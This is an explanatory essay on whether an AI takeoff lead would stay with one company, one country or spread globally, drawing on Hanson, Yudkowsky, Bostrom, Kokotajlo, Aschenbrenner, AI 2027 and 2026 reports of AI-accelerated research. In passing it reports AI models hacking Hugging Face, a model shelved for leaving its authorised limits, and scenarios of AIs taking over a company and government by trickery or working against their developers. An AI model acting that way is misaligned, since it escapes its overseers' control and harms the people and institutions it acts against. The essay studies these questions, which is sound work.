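# Nation-level rather than firm-level locality in AI takeoff

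## What it means for an AI takeoff to be confined to a country

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Locality is the degree to which a takeoff stays with one actor while everyone else falls behind. In most early writing, that actor was a single research project or company. It could also be a country with several companies that are close to one another and well ahead of every foreign competitor, or a group of allied countries.

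Locality matters most if the takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people do, and its successors would do better again. Whether this process accelerates or dies out depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) represents this with k, a symbol borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. If one unit of improvement in an AI's research ability leads to k further units, then at k = 0.5 the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, approaching a total of two. At k = 1.1 each round's gain is larger than the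 last, and after ten rounds it is 2.6 times the initial gain. Yudkowsky treats the actual value of k as an open problem.

If k passes one inside a single laboratory, that laboratory pulls ahead of the others if the improvements stay there, while the whole field speeds up together if they spread. How local the takeoff is therefore depends largely on which improvements spread beyond the laboratory and whether they stay within the country.

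### How "local" came to mean one project

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over whether one small project could outrun the world. They did it in a long series of blog posts, which reappeared as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for very sudden growth in an AI's abilities.)

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, whose tools are each useful for improving the others. The firm sells next to nothing and keeps its main improvements to itself, planning to come out only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose programme was to use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed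 the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system to a thousand professionals, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about AI, which could rewrite the part of itself that does the inventing, whereas people invented science and writing with brains they could not redesign.

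Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%, though his estimate is at best a rough guide to Yudkowsky's view.

The terms "local" and "global" takeoff come from the same few weeks. Hanson had listed the factors that decide how far the best of several competing firms finishes ahead of the second best, including the number of competitors and how much information leaks between them. Yudkowsky complained in a comment that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. The competitors Hanson described were firms making something like lawnmowers or cell phones, and the feared winner was a small team or a single machine, so "local" came to mean confined to one project.

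Yudkowsky used the same two extremes in his 2013 report. In the extremely local case, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and a seven-day lead grows large enough for the leader to shut down its competitors. In the extremely global case, a great many projects trade their improvements freely, and no lead is ever large.

Countries play no part in either scenario, but both Yudkowsky and Hanson reasoned about countries in developing them. Yudkowsky opened his discussion of locality by asking why the nation with the most knowledge does not pull further and further ahead of the next one. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, he argued, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Hanson came closer to describing a national or regional lead. In his June 2008 Overcoming Bias post, *Outside View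 of Singularity*, he noted that Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal more on everyone outside it. He used this to argue against the fear of an AI in a basement taking over the world, but it also fairly describes a lead that neighbouring countries share and outsiders do not.

Later writers distinguished less carefully between nations, projects and AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked how a "nation/project/AI" might get far ahead, as if the three were interchangeable, and treated a coalition as just another project. He also recalled that England passed laws to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs carried the blueprints out anyway. He thought the laws failed because a whole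 economy leaks far more than an AI project does. If he is right, a company might keep a secret that its country could not, which is a reason to distinguish the two.

### The prize at the end of a lead

Who is ahead matters because a large enough lead might be permanent. The standard term for such a lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a superiority, in technology and in other respects, sufficient for complete world domination. The holder could then choose whether to form what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his condition: a project gets a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between its capability and that of other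 projects is big enough.

The size of the leader matters too, because the same weapon might be much more useful to a state than to the people who built it. In a discussion of Grace's guide, one reader proposed the American atomic monopoly of the 1940s as a near case, since the United States could in principle have bombed Soviet cities before the Soviet Union recovered. Grace found this plausible for the United States, which was a large fraction of the world, but thought that any small group inside the bomb project would have struggled to do the same. Another reader doubted that even the United States could have done it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. In a guest note to the same guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or perhaps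 stay within one country or coalition during a war.

### Measuring a lead, at home and abroad

A lead is the time a rival needs to match what the leader can do today. Bostrom and Kokotajlo both describe leads in months, which makes companies comparable even when they build different things. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next ones.

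Suppose companies A and B are in the same country and company C is abroad. B will need two months to match what A can do today, and C will need eight. A therefore leads its nearest rival, B, by two months and its nearest foreign rival, C, by eight. Both figures are correct, but quoting one without saying which it is will mislead people about the other.

The lead over the nearest foreign rival can equal the lead over the nearest rival anywhere, but it can never be shorter. That leaves three basic patterns:

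| Pattern | A's lead over B (same country) | A's lead over C (abroad) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-level locality | 8 months | 10 months |
| Nation-level locality | 2 months | 8 months |
| Global takeoff | 2 months | 3 months |

Nation-level locality means that several companies in one country are roughly level with each other and all far ahead of companies abroad. In firm-level locality, one company is far ahead of every other, including those in its own country. In a global takeoff, no company or country is far ahead of the others.

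One way to tell a company's lead from a country's is to imagine that A closes tomorrow. With nation-level locality, B reaches A's present level in two months and C reaches it six months after B, so the country keeps most of its advantage. With firm-level locality, on the figures above, B reaches that level only two months before C, so nearly all of the apparent national lead belonged to A.

Real cases will fall between the rows. If A leads B by five months and C by fourteen, the lead is partly the company's and partly the country's. The same arithmetic applies to a bloc of allies, with "abroad" meaning outside the bloc. If C's country is an ally of A's and the next competitor is a year behind all three companies, the lead belongs to the bloc, not to any single country.

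There is no agreed number of months at which a lead becomes large, partly because a month matters more when the field moves faster. Kokotajlo assumed, using a figure from Christiano, that the future will resemble the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, so a three-year lead would be like a lead of 30 to 300 years in that era. By the same conversion, A's eight-month lead over C in the example would be like a lead of 7 to 67 years, and its two-month lead over B like one of 2 to 17 years. The ranges are wide because the multiplier is a guess, but they show how a lead of a few months could be large over a domestic rival and enormous over a foreign one.

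This is harder to measure from outside than the example suggests, because the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, includes unreleased models. Release dates therefore reflect publishing habits as well as abilities. A might wait months to release a model that C would have released at once. The eight-month gap is also a forecast. It could close in a day if someone stole A's best model and gave it to C, and it might grow if C could not buy enough chips.

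### What a border can hold in

So far, only capability, the ability to build and run the most advanced systems, has been confined to the country. Control is the power to decide what those systems do. People usually use "benefits" to mean the income, better medicine or cheaper software that come from using them. Capability, control and benefits need not stay in the same place.

Suppose A sells access to its best model over the internet to customers in C's country. Much of the benefit then goes abroad, but the capability stays in A's country because the customers never receive the model. If A instead published an open-weight model, people in every country could immediately download its trained parameters and run it, though they might not gain the skill to build its successor. If A's government took charge of the company, control would pass from managers to officials, but C's capabilities would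 not change.

Nation-level locality, as defined here, is a claim about capability. Whether the country's government controls what its companies can do, and whether the rest of the world shares in the gains, are separate questions. Bostrom drew part of this distinction when he separated the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. Grace took it further, pointing out that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society might control different copies. She thought this was the usual outcome with new technologies.

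### Why locality is a different question from speed

People often conflate a takeoff's speed with its locality. In a June 2008 post, Hanson suggested that the next great change in economic growth would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. He denied that one small group would capture the gains. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the 2008 debate by saying that Hanson expected a gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky expected a takeoff that was both fast and local. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him describing a "fast, local increase in capability", with fast meaning weeks or hours. Kokotajlo considered a slower takeoff, in which progress is continuous and many parties contribute to it, and still put the chance that one project or AI could gain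 a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

The speed of a takeoff affects how local it is. A rival two months behind has time to catch up in a ten-year takeoff but very little in a six-week one, and Yudkowsky held that large enough returns on self-improvement would produce a single winner almost regardless of other factors. But a forecast of a fast takeoff is not enough to predict whether a company, a country or no single actor would win.

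There are four main views on how local an AI takeoff would be. The first is that a single company could pull ahead of everyone, including other companies in its own country, because its AI systems would improve faster than others could copy them. The second is that a country would hold the lead, because rivals within it learn from one another quickly, while borders and chip restrictions hold back rivals abroad. The third, held by people closer to Hanson, is that know-how and products will spread so widely that no country stays far ahead for long. The fourth is as much a recommendation as a forecast: allied countries should build advanced AI together so that they share any lead.

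## The view that one company could pull away alone

Companies usually lose an advantage once rivals copy it. People who expect one AI company to pull away think AI could be an exception, because the AI a company develops would go on to make further discoveries. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued this mainly for a takeoff lasting days to months. Kokotajlo extended the argument to a takeoff lasting years, then withdrew a central part of it. The current version of the view is about companies that use their best models for research before anyone outside can use them.

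### A few insights and a machine to use them

Hanson thought progress comes from thousands of small insights, applied to minds as well as tools. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into how thinking works could matter much more, and he pointed to human evolution. People and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only a few million years ago and have similar brains, though the human one is three or four times as large. Yet only people have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that modest changes to a mind's design can have enormous effects, so a team that found the right changes could jump far ahead of other teams.

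Self-improvement would then widen the gap, because one laboratory's AI would be doing its research while its rivals still worked at human speed. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects would trade improvements the way firms trade parts, since a change that helps one design may be useless in another.

Grace asked her reading group why intelligence should explode when investments grow steadily, even though money also earns more money. One reader answered that improving one's own mind is a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth looks steady from inside but would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This is a fair answer about speed, but it gives less support to the idea of a single winner, because many firms and several countries shared in modern growth.

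### How large the winner would be

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the size of the successful project would depend on what the last step requires. If it takes only one more insight on top of published work, a small group could supply it. If the route is to scan and simulate a human brain, which needs expensive equipment and many kinds of expertise, only a large organisation could manage it. A small project could also more easily escape a government's attention.

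Bostrom expected a head start to grow because of what he called the crossover, the point after which an AI's further improvement comes mostly from its own work rather than from people outside. Suppose two projects follow the same path four months apart, and it takes eight months to reach the crossover and two more to reach superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. When the leader gets there in month ten, the follower is six months along the path, two months short of the crossover. The follower is still only four months behind, but the leader has a superintelligent AI and the follower's AI improves mostly through human effort.

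The gap opens late in this example because, as Grace explained, most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader.

Christiano doubted that one project could grow big enough to outcompete the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to do so, and that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. This objection weakens as companies grow, because a company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold gain to match the output of Christiano's team after a 10,000-fold gain.

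A reader replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can take what others produce. Another cited Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large empires with a few hundred men each. Others pointed out that disease and large numbers of local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Years later, Kokotajlo said that an AI could find human allies too. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that a very rich firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's. He allowed one exception, which was that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else and the world had not seen the change coming, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them.

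### Kokotajlo's argument for a slower takeoff

The view that one company could pull away alone is more plausible if the takeoff is sudden. The usual objection is that in a gradual takeoff, rivals improve too, so a single project could dominate only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that this conclusion does not follow.

Kokotajlo began with military history, borrowing the Elo ratings that chess players use, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 400-point advantage over the whole world of 1910. By this reasoning,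 a country 30 years ahead of everyone could have conquered the world, but this never happened because several great powers were always close together. He admitted that he was no historian, and these ratings are his guesses.

At the speed he assumed for an AI takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should have the same effect as a 30-year lead would have had then. He used a simple model to explain how a project might get such a lead. Each project publishes or hoards its discoveries, and everyone can use the published ones. If there are 1,000 public discoveries, and project A has hoarded 50 and project B 30, A can use 1,050 and B only 1,030. A therefore leads even if B and the other projects together discover far more than A. If having more discoveries also makes a project discover faster, A's advantage grows.

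Hoarding works only if the company can keep its secrets and its funding lasts. Kokotajlo argued that spies and leakers would not become 10 to 100 times as effective just because research had sped up, since they would still be people working inside human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a leading project for about five years. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

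Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies would "go quiet", using public research while keeping their own results to themselves. The leader would start with a one-year lead, which leaks, spying and sales might cut to six months. He equated six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial revolution, but his multiplier gives 5 to 50. Six months would be worth 30 years only if the takeoff ran at least 60 times as fast as the industrial revolution, so his scenario needs a faster takeoff than he implied.

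He also considered whether the laggards could unite and cut the leader off from their research. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few gifted people talking face to face than on millions of transactions.

### The mistake he found

Kokotajlo later recommended leaving his essay out of LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2019. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he said he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

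Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 ideas a year. The leader is then three years ahead. If progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival finds 1,000 ideas a year and can close the same gap in less than four months. The lead has shrunk by nine-tenths, even though the leader has kept all its secrets.

How much the lead shrinks depends on where progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project hoards everything, the distance between the cars grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap becomes much smaller. He concluded that a leader in this position would find keeping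 a three-year lead through the takeoff almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

A commenter thought the flaw changed only the size of the margins. Kokotajlo disagreed. He said the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the less likely any project is to gain a decisive advantage.

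He still thought a technological lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that such leads are reasonably common. He also still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He agreed with another commenter that secrets might leak more slowly than research speeds up, but did not know if this would be enough to offset the shrinking.

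Christiano had accepted that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, not one that fought the United States. He usually imagined this happening after AIs had taken over the company. If that is possible, a company could gain a country's power without first matching its size.

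### Keeping the best model in-house

Kokotajlo's correction makes the argument depend on how much of a company's progress comes from its own work. If its best model does much of its research, and nobody else has that model, the company makes more progress on its own and relies less on discoveries that its rivals can also use.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led about a quarter of the work by August 2026. The share was under 1% in February,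 according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction in more than 90% of the measured work.

Anthropic worked out the 26% share from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge work done by AI is risky. Even a perfect measurement of the share would not show how much faster research is going. If Claude takes over tasks that were never holding the researchers up, the company may hardly move faster.

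In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the two versions and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

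METR also made its own estimate after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty.

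These figures may exaggerate the gain in general ability because the tasks behind them are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR put little weight on employees' claims to be around 12 times as productive, which came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

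Unreleased models matter most for the question of locality, because a company could be pulling ahead without its public models showing it. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's corresponding figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), noted that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

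Companies held back other models in 2026 too. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, and Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But withholding a model from customers gives a company a research lead only if the company uses the model for research, and it may not. OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

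Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is close to what Kokotajlo predicted, though Anthropic's stated reasons include safety as well as competition.

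None of this shows that Anthropic is pulling away, because METR examined only one company. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. If A doubles its pace and B does not, A makes two years of progress in the next year while B makes one, and the lead grows to 18 months. If both double their pace, B can reach A's present level in three months instead of six. OpenAI is also trying to automate its research and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, so a speed-up at Anthropic could be part of a general one. Different companies have held the lead before. Outsiders would need comparable figures from several companies to tell whether one company is speeding up or all of them are, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that such evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

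## The view that the lead belongs to a country

Anthropic's figures alone cannot rule out that all the leading American companies are speeding up at once. If they are, none of them gains on the others, but together they may be pulling away from everyone abroad. People who expect a country to hold the lead usually believe two independent claims. The causal claim is that companies in one country draw on the same chips, electricity, investors, researchers and laws, so they stay close together while foreign companies fall behind. The political claim is that the state will take command of its companies once AI matters enough, so it makes little difference which company was ahead.

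Either claim could be true without the other. If only the causal claim holds, companies A and B in one country might be level, with company C abroad eight months behind, but nobody could make A and B act together. If only the political claim holds, A might be far ahead of both B and C, and the government might then take A over. The state would control the lead, but the lead would still depend on one organisation.

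### What companies in one country share

The causal claim is easiest to see with compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. A rule that stops C from buying the best chips does not affect B. In *AI 2027*, a fictional account of a takeoff by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China holds 10%. With that gap, an American company that fell behind could rent computers from other American companies and try again, but a Chinese company would find this much harder.

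Know-how may also spread more easily within a country than between countries. In the scenario, employees of the leading company go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the leader's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

Still, these resources are less national than they look. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) pointed out that American data centres depend on Chinese components, that Taiwan does most of the manufacturing and packaging of AI chips, and that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. If a domestic rival stays close to the leading firm because the leader's know-how leaks, a foreign rival might stay close for the same reason. The causal claim works only if know-how reaches rivals at home well before it reaches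 rivals abroad.

### Why Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the political claim in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He has a financial interest in the subject because he founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

He thought superintelligence would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. If so, the companies building it would be running the country's most important defence project, even if they didn't see it that way.

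Aschenbrenner then argued that private companies could not keep their AI systems secret. A thief who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, has the whole system. He doubted that any private company could protect its weights once stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. A proper defence would mean vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, moving their work into secure government facilities and physically protecting the data centres. He thought the need for such security was almost enough on its own to make a government project necessary.

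If a company did keep its secrets, its chief executive would have sole command of the most powerful weapon in the world. Aschenbrenner thought the executive might be able to overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them by then. He preferred to rely on the courts, laws and military traditions that already restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons. He also thought competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, because each would fear the others would carry on.

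Aschenbrenner presented his conclusion as a forecast more than a recommendation. He expected something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps with the laboratories agreeing to merge under heavy pressure. The government would not necessarily buy the companies or employ their researchers. He expected it to act late and then quickly, and gave two precedents. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid-19, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. After Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale bomb effort began only in December 1941.

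A national lead depends heavily on whether the government secures the laboratories before foreign spies steal their work. Harris and Harris thought that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and that until someone secured them there was "no lead for us to lose". They suggested that the Chinese government might know more than the American government about OpenAI's latest advances, because American agencies do not spy on American companies. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, but many of the most serious allegations come from unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check them.

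Aschenbrenner's remedy is also in tension with the causal claim. Locked buildings and monitored researchers would keep secrets from domestic rivals as well as from China. If the state secured each laboratory separately, the leader might pull away from those rivals too, and the result would be firm-level locality. Merging the rivals into one national project, an effort that the government directs, funds or owns, would avoid this because the company's lead and the country's would then be the same.

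### The forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. That period has not ended, but enough time has passed for some of the steps he described to have happened.

Aschenbrenner thought a frightening demonstration, such as AI systems hacking critical infrastructure on their own, would help to persuade officials. OpenAI's models did hack Hugging Face in 2026, although Hugging Face is an AI company rather than critical infrastructure. At the end of September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the country's top intelligence official would lead it. It is meant to coordinate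 federal work so that America continues to lead the world in superintelligence, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Keeping the lead in the country is therefore official policy, and an intelligence chief is in charge of it, much as Aschenbrenner predicted.

The government has not taken charge of the companies, though. Under the accord, they promised to monitor their own models, hire outside auditors and set up an independent board, which is due to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation. These commitments resemble the voluntary promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 more than the merger that Aschenbrenner thought might follow them. The new force is also supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations, which a weapons programme would not normally do. One clearer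 use of state power was a June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two American models.

Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would become more involved, but it is too early to say whether they will take over. His forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he allowed for a project "in one form or another", including ordinary defence contracts. A stricter test would be whether the government decides who works on the most capable models and where those models run, powers the accord does not give it.

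Other predictions in the essay series have had mixed results. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, rated three of the major ones as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. That error weakens the case for locking down laboratories, since a country gains less from guarding its own models if strong ones are available to everyone. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) recorded his prediction that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but nobody outside the intelligence services can easily tell whether he was right, because successful spying leaves little public evidence.

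Some people who strongly oppose a national project also doubt that governments will stay out. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt advanced AI development. They had seen no credible account of how light regulation could last once AI became militarily and economically important. They also thought that an American national project would carry a high risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of a lasting authoritarian regime. They therefore agree with Aschenbrenner's forecast, but not because they want it to come true.

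### A national race, month by month

*AI 2027* is the most detailed scenario of a takeoff in which states matter. Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2019 that a single project could pull ahead, wrote it with four others after about 25 tabletop exercises. They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. They described the story as one possible future.

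"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. China's leader then decides to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share what they know, and over the following year their best researchers merge into a group led by DeepCent. A new secure site next to a nuclear power plant receives more than 80% of the country's new chips.

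In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic research (the search for better training methods). OpenBrain keeps the model in-house and briefs the government. Someone in the cabinet raises nationalisation, but the president's advisers from the technology industry warn against it, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. China steals Agent-2 in February. With help from an insider, its agents copy about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers in less than two hours.

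Washington's involvement then grows in stages:

- After the theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.
- In May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance.
- In August, wiretaps on employees catch the last Chinese spy. Officials also draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defence, to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors.
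- In October, after a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company, the government gets seats on a joint oversight committee. It considers replacing the chief executive and backs down when employees protest.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain never becomes a state enterprise. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's five writers, compares the company's final relationship with the government to that of a defence contractor in his Astral Codex Ten summary, *Introducing AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner had already made the same comparison.

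The scenario supports the political claim better than the causal one, because America's lead in the story belongs to one company. In July 2027 the other American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, so they appear to be about six months behind. DeepCent, helped by the theft, is two months behind in August. If OpenBrain closed, the first company to replace it might well be Chinese.

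Centralisation also matters for compute. American companies together have seven times as much compute as China, but OpenBrain alone has only twice as much as DeepCent, which controls nearly all of China's. The data centres in the contingency plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50% and give it five times as much as DeepCent. On this account, a country gets the full benefit of its resources only if someone can put them in one place. In the story, the Chinese government does this a year before the Americans make a plan to do so.

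### What the forecasters got right and what came late

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than expected. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late, and coding scores on one well-known test rose much less than predicted. AI's contribution to research was also behind, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

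At 65% of the original speed, the scenario's year of takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff, the group put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The research speed-up may have partly caught up with the scenario since then. The scenario has AI making algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, which is close to METR's figure for Anthropic. However, METR's baseline is the company's own recent past, when AI was already helping, while the scenario's baseline is research done without AI, so the figures are not directly comparable.

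The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the graders thought the real gap between the leading American companies was zero to two months. This is much better evidence for the causal claim than anything in the story. It is still an estimate, and one reader objected that no company was clearly ahead any more, because each was best at different things. The graders did not assess how far behind the Chinese companies were, and they could not yet judge the nationalisation, theft and oversight committee, which the story sets in 2026 and 2027.

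### Whether a government would act as one

The main objection to treating the country as the unit is that governments may be too slow or too divided to act as one. Aschenbrenner conceded that the American government would be "incredibly late and hamfisted", but thought it would eventually succeed, as it did with the atomic bomb. Delay matters more in an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, eight months pass between the theft and the oversight committee, and by June OpenBrain is doing algorithmic research at ten times the normal speed. At that speed, an eight-month delay would span nearly seven years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

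Another reason the bomb is a doubtful precedent is that American officials controlled the Manhattan Project's money, sites and staff from the start of the full-scale effort, whereas AI companies already have their own. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

In late 2026, American politics seemed more divided over AI than mobilised behind it. Trump dismissed fears that AI could escape human control and insisted that nobody could hold back its development. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called for state ownership. A government under these conflicting pressures might do very little, or change course at each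 election.

This kind of division threatens the political claim more than the causal one. American companies can keep hiring one another's staff and renting the same data centres while politicians in Washington argue, and existing restrictions on chip sales can stay in force without a new decision. The United States could then be well ahead of every other country while its government had little say in what the leading companies did.

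## The view that the lead would spread across borders

People who expect a lead in AI to fade think know-how spreads too easily, and AI is useful in too many places, for a company or a country to stay far ahead for long. They can still expect a fast takeoff, as Hanson did.

### Many small improvements, widely traded

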